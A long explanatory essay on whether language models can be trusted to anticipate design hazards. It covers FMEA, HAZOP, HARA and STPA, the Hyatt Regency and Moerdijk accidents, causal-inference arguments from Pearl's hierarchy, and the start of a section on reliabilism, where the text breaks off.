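# Can language models be trusted to anticipate the harms of an engineering design?

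## How engineers look for harm before a design is built

Hazard analysis means trying to work out, before building a design, how it could fail, whom the failure could hurt and what to change. Car makers, chemical companies and aircraft builders do it routinely, using worksheets, guide words and long team meetings. In recent years, some engineers have begun to use language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for parts of the job. A model can draft a table in minutes that would take a team many sessions to fill in.

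Engineers and researchers disagree about whether to trust language models to anticipate a design's harms. Critics argue that a system trained to predict text does not understand why a design works, and so cannot do the job safely. Others reply that only a model's measured reliability matters, or that simulation software and human engineers can supply what the model lacks. Much of the disagreement is about what the job requires.

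*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a chain of events in which moisture gets into a pressure tank, the metal corrodes and weakens, the tank ruptures under its operating pressure, and fragments injure people or damage equipment. To anticipate this, an engineer has to find the failure mode, the specific way in which a part or function can stop doing what it should, which here is the rupture of the tank wall. The engineer traces the causes back to the moisture and the effects forward to the injured operator, and rates how bad the outcome would be and how likely it is. The engineer then chooses safeguards, such as a thicker wall, a coating, a relief valve, a barrier around the tank, or a schedule of inspections. The analysis and safeguards have to cover the tank's whole life, because corrosion takes years and a tank that passes every test on delivery may be dangerous a decade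 later.

In this work, a hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions. The tank's thinned wall is a hazard even when nobody is near it. Downstream harm occurs beyond the failed part. It may affect other systems, users or bystanders, and it may appear years later.

Four methods organise most of this work in the industries where language models have been tried. They differ mainly in where the analyst starts.

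### FMEA

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts of a design. It is a table in which each row covers one part or function, and the columns list its failure modes, their effects and causes, and a set of ratings. The US Department of Defense coined the name in a 1949 military standard, according to NHTSA, the US road safety agency.

VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023), a brochure from the quality centre of the German car industry, sets out the current procedure in seven steps. The team plans and scopes the analysis, breaks the product into parts, assigns functions to the parts, works out how each function can fail, rates the risk, chooses improvements and checks that they work, and documents the result. A new project usually begins with a copy of a "baseline" FMEA, which records lessons from the company's earlier products, so much of ordinary FMEA consists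 of systematically recalling what the company has already learned.

Here is a sample row for the camera in a lane-centering system, which steers a car to keep it in the middle of its lane. The ratings are invented for illustration.

| Function | Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Cause | Occurrence | Present control | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locate the lane markings | Reading 40 cm too far left | Car drifts into the next lane; possible collision | 10 | Camera bracket works loose | 3 | Software compares camera with map | 5 |

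Each rating runs from 1 to 10, and 10 is the worst. A detection rating of 10 means that the present checks would almost certainly miss the problem. For decades teams multiplied the three ratings into a risk priority number:

RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

The row above scores 10 × 3 × 5 = 150 out of a possible 1,000. The team would work through its list from the highest score to the lowest.

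Multiplying the three ratings can give a serious failure mode the same RPN as a minor one. In an example from Quality Digest (2020), one failure mode has ratings of 10, 8 and 3 and another has 3, 8 and 10, so both score 240, even though the first can kill a customer and the second can at most annoy one. Older practice addressed this by requiring attention to any failure mode with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN. A more basic objection is that the ratings are ranks. An occurrence rating of 8 does not mean that a failure happens twice as often as one rated 4, so it is unclear what the product of three such ratings measures.

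AIAG (2008), the US car industry body, suggested in its manual that teams should not use the RPN as their primary means of assessing risk. In 2019 AIAG and its German counterpart, VDA, issued a joint handbook that replaced the RPN with the action priority, a table that assigns high, medium or low priority to each combination of the three ratings. Severity weighs most, then occurrence, then detection, so the failure mode that can kill gets a high priority and the annoying one does not. AIAG's *(FMEA) Failure Mode & Effects Analysis* lists GM, Ford, Stellantis, BMW and the Volkswagen Group among the manufacturers that accept the handbook. SAE International (2021) added the action priority to its own FMEA standard, J1739.

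A better table does not correct a bad rating, however, and an occurrence rating is a guess unless field data or a test supports it. When researchers working for NHTSA carried out an FMEA on a generic lane-centering system, they listed functions, failure modes, effects and causes but went no further, because without a specific design they had no data for the likelihood and detection columns.

### HAZOP

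In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), the team starts with ways the design could deviate from its intended operation. The method comes from process plants, where the team goes through each flow and applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "less".

For a pipe that carries cooling water to a chemical reactor, the guide word "no" gives the deviation "no flow". The team asks what could cause it (a pump stops, someone leaves a valve shut, a strainer clogs) and what would follow (the reactor overheats and its pressure climbs). It then notes the existing safeguards, perhaps a low-flow alarm, and records an action, such as checking that the alarm does not share a power supply with the pump. The team then considers "less flow", "more flow" and "reverse flow" before moving to the next pipe.

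The same procedure works for functions that involve no fluid. The international guide to the method suggests 11 guide words and lets analysts adapt them, and the NHTSA study used seven for its lane-centering system. With them, the analysts asked what would happen if a function failed completely, did too much or too little, worked intermittently, acted in the wrong direction, started without being requested, or got stuck. For the steering command, the last of these, "locked function", would mean that the car holds its last steering angle as the road begins to bend.

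The guide words help a team consider failures beyond the ones it happens to remember. Pairing functions with guide words is clerical work that a computer program could do. The next column is harder to fill in, because someone has to work out what the deviation would do to this particular plant or car.

### HARA

Hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) is part of ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) places it in the concept phase, along with the system definition and the first safety concept. The team imagines a hazard occurring in a particular driving situation and rates severity, exposure and controllability. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure runs from E0 to E4, depending on how common the driving situation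 is. Controllability runs from C0 to C3, where C3 means that the driver or others would find the harm difficult or impossible to avoid.

These three classes fix the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which determines how rigorous the development work has to be. The lowest outcome is QM, for which ordinary quality management is enough. Above it come A, B, C and D, with D the most demanding. The standard gives the result as a lookup table, but for classes of 1 and above a simple sum reproduces it:

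| S + E + C | Result |
|---|---|
| 10 | ASIL D |
| 9 | ASIL C |
| 8 | ASIL B |
| 7 | ASIL A |
| 6 or less | QM |

Suppose the lane-centering system steers the car out of its lane at motorway speed. A crash could kill someone, so severity is S3. Motorway driving is common, so exposure is E4. If the driver is looking at a phone and cannot react in time, controllability is C3. The three numbers add up to 10, which gives the hazard a rating of ASIL D. The same hazard gets ASIL B if the driver has both hands on the wheel and can easily correct the error, because controllability is then C1 and the sum is 8.

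In the NHTSA study, the five vehicle-level hazards ranged from ASIL B to ASIL D for systems that keep the driver engaged in driving. For partly automated systems that might let the driver's attention lapse, and for all higher levels of automation, all five were rated D. A correct rating thus depends on predicting how people will behave, which engineers can't do from the circuit diagram. A wrong rating also affects later work, because each hazard passes its ASIL on to a safety goal and from there to the detailed requirements. The study derived 47 functional safety requirements, and 26 additional ones, from those five hazards.

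### STPA

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) grew out of dissatisfaction with the older methods. Leveson and Thomas observe that engineers doing an FMEA divide the system into components, study each one separately and then combine the results. This is sound only if the components behave the same alone as they do together and do not interact indirectly, such as through feedback loops. Many older electromechanical machines came close enough to meeting these conditions, but systems full of software often do not.

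Their examples include the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that used descent engines to slow its fall. Sensors on its legs detected landing so that the software could shut the engines down, but they also produced false signals as the legs unfolded. Engineers expected these signals, but nobody had written them into the software requirements. The software registered a landing and cut the engines while the craft was still 40 metres above the ground. The sensors and the software both worked as specified, so a search for broken parts would have found nothing.

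An STPA therefore starts from losses and control. In the four steps Thomas (2020) lays out, analysts define the losses and hazards they want to prevent, draw the control structure (who or what commands what, and what feedback comes back), identify unsafe control actions, and work out scenarios that could produce them. Thomas (2013) lists four ways a control action can be unsafe: the controller fails to give a command that safety requires, gives an unsafe one, gives a safe one too early or too late, or stops it too soon or continues it too long.

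A sample entry, from the handbook's analysis of an aircraft brake system control unit (BSCU), reads "BSCU Autobrake provides Brake command during a normal takeoff". JASA's *UCA(Unsafe Control Action)の識別のコツ* (2025), a Japanese tip sheet on the method, splits it into its five parts:

- the source (the automatic brake)
- the type (provides)
- the control action (the brake command)
- the context (a normal takeoff)
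- a link to a hazard

The hazard is that the aircraft slows down after passing the speed by which the crew must decide whether to abandon the takeoff. The command that slows it would be correct on landing, so the danger comes entirely from the context.

Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison so far, STPA has found all the causal scenarios that the traditional methods found, and many more, at lower cost. They are the method's leading advocates, and they cite presentations at MIT's own STPA workshops for some of the comparisons, so a reader may want to discount the claim somewhat. The NHTSA study used STPA alongside traditional methods. It ran both HAZOP and STPA to identify hazards and merged the two lists, then ran both FMEA and STPA to find causes.

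### The Hyatt Regency walkways

The collapse of two suspended walkways at the Hyatt Regency Hotel in Kansas City shows, through very simple mechanics, why a list of part failures may miss a hazard. The walkways fell into the crowded lobby on 17 July 1981. The Missouri Court of Appeals put the death toll at 114 in *Duncan v. Missouri Bd. for Architects, Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors* (1988).

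The second-floor walkway hung directly below the fourth-floor one. Steel rods ran down from the roof. At each hanging point, the rod passed through a hollow steel beam under the walkway, and a nut and washer below the beam held the beam up. In the original drawings, a single rod ran from the roof through the upper beam to the lower beam. During construction, the steel fabricator's drawings showed two rods instead. One ran from the roof to the upper beam, and the other started at the upper beam, a few inches to the side, and ran down to the lower beam.

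The change matters, though it looks trivial. It is like two people hanging from one rope, each gripping it with their own hands, when the lower person lets go and holds on to the upper person's ankles instead. The rope carries the same weight as before, but the upper person's grip has to support two bodies.

Call the load that each walkway puts on one hanging point P. The loads are then as follows.

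| Element | One continuous rod | Two rods |
|---|---|---|
| Rod from roof to upper beam | 2P | 2P |
| Rod from upper to lower beam | P | P |
| Connection at lower beam | P | P |
| Connection at upper beam | P | 2P |

Only the last line changes. Someone who checked the rods against the new drawings would have found the same forces in them as before.

Marshall, Pfrang and colleagues (1982) reported the loads and strengths in *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse*, for the US National Bureau of Standards. P was 20.3 kips under the loads the engineers should have designed for (a kip is a thousand pounds of force, about 4.4 kilonewtons). The change raised the load on the upper connection to 40.7 kips, which is twice P, apart from rounding. With the normal safety factor of 1.67, a connection built to the city's code should have withstood at least 68 kips. The investigators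 tested replicas and pieces of the wreckage, and estimated that the actual connections could hold about 18.6 kips on average. The most heavily loaded connection was carrying at most 21.4 kips on the evening of the collapse, and nearly 19 of those were the weight of the walkways themselves.

Marshall and colleagues calculated that the original design, with continuous rods, would also have fallen short of the code, giving the connections only about 60 percent of the required strength. Those connections would still have held the crowd that was there. After the change, the connections could barely support the empty walkways.

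A list of typical part failures for this structure would include a snapped rod, a cracked weld, below-grade steel and a loose nut. Marshall and colleagues concluded that neither materials nor workmanship played a significant role in starting the collapse. The hazard lay in the load path, the route by which the weight of the walkways travelled up to the roof. "Connection overloaded" is a valid row in an FMEA, and a careful team might have written it, but the row would have looked much the same before and after the change. To rate it correctly, somebody had to trace the load through the new arrangement and find that the connection carried 2P.

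The Missouri Court of Appeals explained that a fabricator can take simple connections straight from the steel industry's standard manual. The manual did not contain all the information needed to design these connections. They were different partly because they were non-redundant, meaning that the failure of one would bring down the whole structure. Linda Hall Library recounts that when the first nut pulled through its beam, its load passed to the nuts on the other rods, which then pulled through too.

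The contractor, the structural engineer and the architect all put their review stamps on the fabricator's drawings, so each had an opportunity to notice the problem. According to STRUCTURE magazine, the project manager conditionally approved the two-rod arrangement, but the final review depended on a formal change request that the fabricator never submitted. The court upheld a finding that the project engineer had assured the architects that the connection was safe without doing the tests or calculations needed to know.

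### Language models and causal understanding

A language model is trained in two stages. In the first, developers train it to predict each next word in an enormous quantity of text (strictly, the next token, which may be a fragment of a word). After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to make the right words more probable. After trillions of predictions, the model can continue almost any kind of document, including a half-finished FMEA table. In the second stage, people or other programs score the model's answers, and further training makes it more likely to produce answers that score well. In mathematics or programming, the score can often reflect whether the answer is correct. When people do the scoring, it also reflects what looked right to them.

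For hazard analysis, an engineer typically gives the model a written description of the design, its requirements, and perhaps earlier FMEAs and passages from a standard, then asks for failure modes, unsafe control actions or ratings. Many models also accept drawings and photographs. Some set-ups add tools, such as a search engine for the company's records, a calculator, or a solver, which is software that computes a design's behaviour from physical equations. Measured performance on these tasks varies a good deal with the method and the set-up.

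A system has causal understanding of a design to the extent that it can correctly predict what would change if someone altered a part, a load or a condition, including in cases that are not on record. Theorists call such a deliberate change an intervention. Causal understanding comes in degrees, and a system may have it for some kinds of design and not others. This sense of "understanding" is narrower than others but more useful to an engineer, because it can be tested in both people and machines. On some other readings of the word, nobody could ever find out whether a model understands a design.

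The requirement about cases not on record matters most. The Hyatt Regency collapse is a standard example in engineering courses, so a model that answers "the load doubles" may only be repeating what it has read. A better test changes the structure. Suppose the builders cut the rod in two but join the pieces with a threaded sleeve beneath the upper beam's nut. The lower walkway's weight then passes from rod to rod, and the upper connection carries P again. Or suppose they keep the two-rod arrangement and hang a third, identical walkway from the beam of the lowest one. The top connection now carries 3P and the middle one 2P. A model that handles many such variants correctly, instead of answering "doubled" every time, has causal understanding of load paths in the sense that an engineer needs.

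Debates about trust tend to conflate three questions: whether the model has causal understanding, whether the task needs it, and whether something else can supply it. A model without causal understanding could still handle some tasks, which critics sometimes overlook. For many decades engineers have recorded how pump seals fail, so a model could produce a decent list of failures from recall alone, much as a team does when it copies a baseline FMEA. A model can't rely on recall to judge the controllability of a new driver-assistance feature, because no earlier table covers what drivers will do with it.

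At the Hyatt Regency, half a page of statics would have shown that the force on the joint was 2P, but nobody did the calculation. A solver can do the arithmetic, but someone still has to recognise that a small change to a rod calls for a new calculation, and then model the joint properly. A program that treats the beam and rod as meeting at an ideal point will give the correct force of 2P but won't show whether a nut can pull through the steel.

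## The case that predicting text cannot support causal judgement

The most formal objection to using language models for hazard analysis comes from the mathematics of cause and effect. Pearl (2018), a computer scientist at UCLA, sorts causal questions into a three-level hierarchy and lists seven tasks that he thinks systems cannot do if they learn only associations. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that information from one level almost never settles questions on the next level up. Sceptics place text prediction on the lowest level, while most questions in hazard analysis belong to the higher levels. If the sceptics are right, a bigger language model will be no better suited to the work than a small one.

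### Seeing, doing and imagining

In a hypothetical fleet of machines, some have a certain bracket on the frame, and some of the frames crack. X = 1 means that a machine has the bracket, and Y = 1 means that its frame has cracked. Pearl's levels apply to this example as follows.

- Seeing: how common are cracks among the machines that have the bracket? In symbols, P(Y = 1 | X = 1).
- Doing: how common would cracks be if engineers fitted the bracket? In symbols, P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)), where "do" marks an intervention.
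- Imagining: this machine had the bracket and cracked, so would it have cracked without it? In symbols, P(Y₀ = 1 | X = 1, Y = 1), where Y₀ is the value Y would have taken with X set to 0.

Choosing a safeguard is a question about doing. Accident investigators often ask questions about imagining.

Bareinboim and colleagues use a pair of dice to distinguish seeing from doing. An observer who sees that the dice add up to 2 knows that both show a one, so their difference is zero. If a scorekeeper instead writes down "2" whatever the dice show, the chance of a zero difference stays at one in six. The sum is recorded as 2 in both cases, but the scorekeeper's entry carries no information about the dice.

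The formal tool behind this is a structural causal model, a set of equations that compute each variable from its direct causes and from background factors. To find the result of an intervention, one replaces the equation for the changed variable with a constant and leaves the other equations alone. With the dice, that means replacing "sum = first die + second die" with "sum = 2".

### Identical records, opposite advice

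Suppose half the machines in the fleet have the bracket. In the company's records, 30% of the machines with the bracket have cracked, compared with 10% of those without it. The design team wants to know whether to fit the bracket to every machine or remove it from all of them.

In causal model A, the bracket causes the cracks, perhaps by concentrating stress at its welds. Fitting it everywhere would give a crack rate of 30%, and fitting it nowhere would give 10%.

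In causal model B, half the machines do heavy duty, and exactly those machines have the bracket. Heavy-duty machines crack at a rate of 30% with the bracket and would crack at 50% without it. Light-duty machines crack at a rate of 10% without the bracket and would crack at 5% with it. The rate for each policy is the average over the two kinds of duty:

bracket everywhere: 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5%

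bracket nowhere: 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30%

| | Causal model A | Causal model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cracks on record, with bracket | 30% | 30% |
| Cracks on record, without bracket | 10% | 10% |
| Cracks if every machine has it | 30% | 17.5% |
| Cracks if no machine has it | 10% | 30% |
| Advice | Remove it | Fit it |

The fleet's crack rate is now 20%. If a team believes A, it will remove the brackets, which will raise the rate to 30% if B is true.

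More records of the same kind won't help, because A and B predict the same proportions however many machines the company inspects. Recording each machine's duty would show that brackets and heavy duty go together, but it would not supply the 50% and the 5%, because the fleet contains no heavy-duty machine without a bracket and no light-duty machine with one. Engineers could settle the matter with an experiment, by fitting brackets to a random half of the fleet and removing them from the rest. A predicts 30% with brackets and 10% without, while B predicts 17.5% with brackets and 30% without.

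The causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues generalises this example. Write M ~₁ M′ when two causal models agree on every probability at the level of seeing, and M ~₂ M′ when they also agree on every probability at the level of doing. Doing "collapses" into seeing, for a true causal model M*, if for every other model M

M* ~₁ M implies M* ~₂ M.

In that case, anyone with complete records could use them to calculate the effect of any intervention. The implication fails in the bracket example, where A ~₁ B holds but P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 0.30 in A and 0.175 in B.

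According to the theorem, almost every causal model has rivals of this kind, both between seeing and doing and between doing and imagining. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have measure zero, so the probability of drawing one at random is zero. Between seeing and doing, there are no exceptions. The proof assumes finitely many variables and no feedback loops. Bareinboim and colleagues add that no amount of data or computing power removes the limit, which is why sceptics are unimpressed by the growth of language models.

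Causal model B shows the gap between doing and imagining. Suppose an investigator asks whether a heavy-duty machine that cracked with its bracket would have cracked without it. Perfect experiments would show that 30% of these machines crack with the bracket and 50% crack without it. The answer is always yes if the machines that crack with the bracket would all also crack without it, and always no if the two groups do not overlap. Both possibilities fit the experiments, because nobody can run the same machine through the same years twice.

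The theorem limits what data alone can establish. Bareinboim and colleagues note that where scientists have found the mechanisms, as in Newtonian physics, they can compute or simulate the answer to any causal question. An engineer who can calculate the stress in the frame with and without the bracket may not need the records. This exception covers a good deal of structural engineering, including the load on the Hyatt Regency connection, but much less of how drivers and plant operators behave.

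### Whether the theorem covers text

Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, applies the theorem to AI, treating next-word prediction as a form of seeing. Fokoué concludes that virtually all current language models are "provably restricted to Level 1 inference", and that any causal reasoning they appear to do must come from regularities in the training data.

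This argument has a gap. A language model is trained on observations of documents, so the theorem limits what it can learn about interfering with documents, for example by making an author write something else. But many documents report what happened when somebody interfered with a machine. A test report that reads "we fitted brackets to fifty machines chosen at random, and nine cracked" is observed text for the model, but it also gives the result of an experiment on brackets. Textbooks also contain Newton's laws, which a reader can use to compute the effects of many interventions without records of anyone trying them.

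*Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026), a paper on learning which experiments to run, makes the same reply. Scientific prose contains many claims about interventions, such as that clamping one variable breaks a spurious correlation between two others. Training on such prose makes a language model more likely to produce similar claims in similar contexts. The patterns in the prose follow real causal structure because the writers understood it. The paper concedes that the model has not learned about causes by experimenting.

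Sceptics can also reply that correct causal assumptions are not enough either. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) points out that, without the right observed frequencies, these assumptions leave the effects of interventions undetermined. Suppose a language model has learned everything about causal model B except the share of machines on heavy duty. The bracket cuts the crack rate from 30% to 17.5% if that share is a half, and from 14% to 7.5% if it is a tenth. Fitting the bracket reduces cracks in both cases, but a company needs to know by how much to decide whether the brackets are worth their cost.

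Plečko and colleagues then tested whether language models know such frequencies, using ten public datasets on the health, income, education and other characteristics of the US population. The models did poorly overall. Because the questions were about people, the result is only indirect evidence of how well models know pump failure rates, but it is still a reason to distrust an occurrence rating that a model supplies from memory. If the company has its own failure data, an engineer can include them in the prompt. Listing failure modes requires much less knowledge of frequencies than rating them does.

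A further reply to Fokoué is that text prediction is only the first stage of training. Bareinboim and colleagues themselves class reinforcement learning, in which a system acts and learns from the results, under "doing". When a language model writes a program, runs it and gets a score for passing the tests, the program is an intervention and the score is its result. Running programs gives the model experience of programs, but it would get this kind of experience of brackets only if its training tasks included a solver or a test rig.

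When people score a language model's answers during training, the model learns how its answers affect people. Fokoué notes that scoring systems built from human preferences respond to surface features such as length, bullet points and a confident tone. A failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) table can have all of these features even if it omits the hazard.

Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, directly tested whether training on interventions teaches a language model to answer questions about them. The training data came from artificial worlds, each a set of 5 to 12 variables linked by known equations. In the test worlds, a hidden common cause made Y tend to be low when X was high, even though raising X raised Y. (The bracket in causal model B is similarly misleading because it is correlated with cracks but prevents them.) Each prompt contained a few records from a world and asked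 what Y would be if somebody set X to a given value.

Raising the share of interventional examples in training from 0% to 100% did not improve the answers when the records in the prompt were observational. Xun then kept the share at 100% and trained separate language models on different kinds of prompt. The results over 50 worlds were as follows.

| Records in the prompt | Right direction | No clear effect | Wrong direction |
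|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Observations and interventions | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Interventions only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

Four wrong answers out of 50 is about what measurement noise would produce. The language model trained on mixed prompts also improved without retraining when Xun deleted the observational records from its prompts, getting the direction right in 7 of 9 worlds.

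The study is a preprint by a single author at a company, and most of its language models had about 25 million parameters, far fewer than commercial models have. In a check at nearly a billion parameters, mixed prompts still produced wrong directions far more often than prompts with interventions alone (about 32% against 6%), but most answers showed no clear effect even with interventions alone. The results count against Fokoué's blanket claim, because a system trained only to predict the next symbol did learn to use evidence from interventions. They also suggest that an engineer who pastes years of field records next to a short test report may get an answer that follows the correlation in the records. Large commercial models may not behave the same way, but this would be easy to check.

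The theorem still limits what people and machines can conclude from records alone. If a language model's only information about a fleet is a table of field data, it cannot establish from that table whether to fit the bracket. It also needs an experimental result, a correct account of the mechanism, or a defensible causal assumption. The theorem does not imply the broader claim that no system trained on text can answer questions about the effects of actions.

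### Causal parrots

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, accept that text may offer a loophole in the theorem, and they base their objection on it. One person can learn that air gets colder with altitude by carrying a thermometer up mountains and analysing the readings, while another can read it on Wikipedia. Both will answer questions about it correctly, but Zečević and colleagues suggest that only the person who learned from the measurements understands it. They call what the Wikipedia reader has "knowing", and think that language models have that at best.

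The formal argument uses a meta-SCM, a structural causal model whose variables are causal facts about some other system. In the bracket example, one causal model describes the machines. A second describes the documents people write about them, including sentences such as "the bracket reduces cracking". Observing the documents can be enough to answer a question about intervening on the machines.

Zečević and colleagues conjecture that language models get causal questions right only when the fact was in the training text and repeating it was the best way to reduce the training error. On this view, further training on specialised data, such as a company's old FMEAs, only changes which facts the model repeats. It also repeats false statements in the text.

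Zečević and colleagues say they cannot prove the conjecture. To do so, they would have to identify the process that put the causal facts into the training data and show that repeating those facts was optimal, and they regard both steps as more or less infeasible. Instead, they tested whether language models answer as the conjecture predicts. On 36 questions about everyday physics, GPT-3 got 61% right and two other models got 11% and 19%. GPT-4 got 92%, but they suspected that its training data included the questions, which they had already published. These models are now several generations old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

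One of their smaller results comes from questions that used invented causes and effects, such as "Quab" and "Blaong", and asked what followed from a stated chain of causes. GPT-4 answered all six correctly, although it could not have read what quabs cause in any document. A defender of the conjecture can reply that GPT-4 was repeating a pattern of inference instead of a fact. But much of what an engineer does with Newton's laws is also applying a general rule to unfamiliar terms, and would then count as parroting too.

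The distinction between knowing and understanding also matters less to a hazard analyst than to a philosopher. Most engineers look up the strength of steel in a table instead of measuring it, and nobody considers this a flaw in their designs. A system can have causal understanding in the testable sense wherever it learned the facts. Zečević and colleagues partly agree, since they formally define a system as causal with respect to a question if it gives the right answer, whatever the source.

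The parrot argument does identify a specific risk. A causal claim holds under certain conditions, which the sentence stating it often leaves out. Someone who did the original experiment has a fair idea of which conditions mattered, but a system that repeats the sentence may keep repeating it after the conditions have changed.

### Accidents in which the safety equipment works

The Shell chemical plant at Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, relied on a claim of this kind. Scientists had shown that the catalyst in its reactors did not react with ethylbenzene, the liquid operators used to warm the reactors at start-up. The catalyst's composition later changed, and nobody repeated the tests.

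Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) describes what followed in 2014, when operators restarted the plant after a short maintenance stop. The ethylbenzene reacted with the new catalyst pellets and gave off gas. Liquid in a separation vessel rose above its limit, so an automatic system closed the route to the flare, the tower where the plant burns off waste gas. This kept liquid out of the flare, as the designers intended, but it also trapped the gas. The operators believed a runaway reaction was impossible and the start-up was going too slowly, so they added heat. The pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it, and the reactor exploded.

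Leveson, who co-wrote the STPA handbook, stresses that the safety devices worked as designed. She argues more broadly that the traditional tools, including HAZOP and fault trees, rest on a 50- to 70-year-old assumption that accidents come from component failures or from deviations that lead to them. Many losses now come from flawed software requirements and from parts that work as intended but interact badly, as on the Mars Polar Lander. Others come from operators who misunderstand the plant's state, or from poor management.

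Leveson supports this with a comparison at a fertilizer plant. An experienced HAZOP team studied a carbon dioxide removal system before start-up and produced 436 actions. The team did not identify the need to cut off a seal gas supply when a unit called the methanator tripped, and this omission contributed to a hydrogen fire. Later, an STPA team that did not know about the fire analysed the design information available before start-up and found the problem. It had less than half the people and less than half the time. The comparison covers only one plant, and Leveson herself says that very few scientific comparisons of the two methods exist.

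A sceptic can extend Leveson's argument to language models, though her paper is not about them. Engineers working under the older assumptions wrote most of the hazard worksheets and accident reports of the past half-century. Leveson complains that most accident reports label a cause as a software or human "failure" and stop there. A language model trained to continue such documents will tend to reproduce their patterns, including ending the analysis at that label.

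One reply is that the training text also includes writing on STPA, and an engineer can tell a language model to use that method. Researchers have begun to measure how well language models then perform. People can show the same bias too, as when a well-qualified HAZOP team missed the seal gas problem.

Even so, if the engineer asks for an FMEA, a language model will probably produce a long and plausible one, and nothing in the table will indicate that an accident is more likely to come from an interaction the table has no row for, so the engineer still has to choose the method. Harmful interactions also depend on the particular design. General text may explain why plants keep liquid out of their flares, but whether doing so at Moerdijk would also trap gas during a start-up depended on how that plant was built and controlled. A language model would have to work that out from drawings and control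 logic that somebody gave it.

### Designs with no accident record

Finally, sceptics argue that a new design has no accident record. Recall may be enough for pump seals, but a model has little to recall when a design is the first of its kind, which is when a company most needs to anticipate harm.

Fokoué gives this argument a mathematical form. A predictor that relies on the causes of an outcome will keep working in new environments, but one that relies on features that merely accompany the outcome will do badly in some new environment, because the association can change. For example, an image classifier may score 99% on chest X-rays by recognising hospital watermarks that happen to go with a diagnosis, and then fail at another hospital. A language model might similarly associate seal failures with the wording of old pump specifications instead of with temperature and pressure.

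*Better Think Thrice* (2026) makes the related point that developers train language models on factual questions, so the models must extrapolate when a question alters a premise, as in "what if this had been different?" Nearly every question about an unbuilt design alters a premise in this way.

But few designs are entirely new. A bridge of unprecedented shape still obeys statics, and its bolts and steel have long records of use. Engineers have always designed things that had no accident record by combining known parts and known laws, and many of those laws are in the training text. Fokoué's result is compatible with this, since it allows any system that tracks causes to cope with new environments. The result is therefore a reason to test language models on unfamiliar designs, but it doesn't show that they will fail. In Xun's experiment, the language model trained on interventions alone was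 tested on worlds larger than any in its training data. It gave usable answers in 16 of 20 and got the direction right in 12 of those. Experiments are needed to show whether commercial language models do something similar with real machines or fall back on familiar patterns.

The argument from novelty is hardest to answer when no known law or past test covers the new element. Without a test, neither a language model nor a chemist could have been sure how the changed catalyst at Moerdijk would behave with hot ethylbenzene. An analyst could have noticed, however, that the word "nonreactive" rested on tests of a different material. Leveson recommends listing the assumptions behind a hazard analysis and watching for changes in them, and suggests that a routine check for changes in the catalyst could have controlled this risk.

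A language model could plausibly help to draft such a list, or search a company's incident reports for signs that an assumption no longer holds. There were such signs at Shell, because the changed catalyst had already caused similar incidents at other sites, though without an explosion. But a model that only repeated the old finding would have made the same mistake as the plant's designers and operators.

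## The case that measured reliability matters more than understanding

The opposing view is that engineers should judge a language model by how often its hazard lists and ratings turn out to be right. They may rely on a model with a good enough record, even if nobody can say whether it understands the design. Much in the history of engineering supports this view.

### Arches built by proportion

For centuries, builders sized masonry arches by simple rules of proportion. Huerta (2006), in *Galileo was Wrong*, explains that for an arch of a given form, the thickness was typically a fixed fraction of the span. At a ratio of one to twenty, a 10-metre arch would be half a metre thick and a 100-metre arch five metres thick. Builders had similar rules for harder problems, such as the buttress of a cross-vault. A review of the paper, *Galileo was wrong* (2007), quotes Huerta's view that the builders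 had a rich theory of their own, "based in the critical observation of masonry building processes", and that they used it to build the Pantheon, the Gothic cathedrals and Hagia Sophia.

Galileo objected that fixed proportions could not work at every size. If a builder doubles every dimension of a structure, its weight grows eightfold, but the cross-section that carries the weight grows only fourfold, so the stress doubles. Larger structures should therefore need proportionally thicker parts. This is correct for a beam, which breaks when the stress exceeds the strength of the material. Huerta argues that it does not apply to masonry arches, where the problem is stability, because the stress in most arches is far too low to crush the stones. An arch stands if the line along which its thrust travels stays inside the masonry, which depends on the arch's shape and not its size.

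So the rule of thumb was right about arches, and Galileo was wrong despite having a theory. But fixed proportions would have failed for long timber beams, and a record of small arches and small beams doesn't show which of the two rules will still hold at ten times the size. Surviving buildings also make the method look more reliable than it was, because the ones that collapsed are no longer there to be counted.

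Engineers have other ways to allow for what they cannot explain. They apply a safety factor, building a structure to carry more than the load they expect, or a proof load, hanging 12 tonnes on a finished hook to conclude that it will hold 10. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that such margins cover the mismatch between an engineer's calculations and the real world. They add that this works only if the stress is identifiable and the system responds to it smoothly, and that software usually meets neither condition. The same is true of a language model. A model that finds every hazard in a chemical plant may still miss one in a kettle, so there is no obvious equivalent of the 12-tonne test.

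### Reliabilism and its main critic

Philosophers call the general position reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. For instance, people are justified in believing what they see in good light, even if they know nothing about the retina.

*Grounds for trust* (2019) applies this idea to computer methods. It starts from a problem that the philosopher Paul Humphreys called epistemic opacity. A computation is opaque to people who cannot check all the steps that would justify its result, and no human can check every step of a large simulation. If justification required checking every step, scientists would have to give up most of their computer results.

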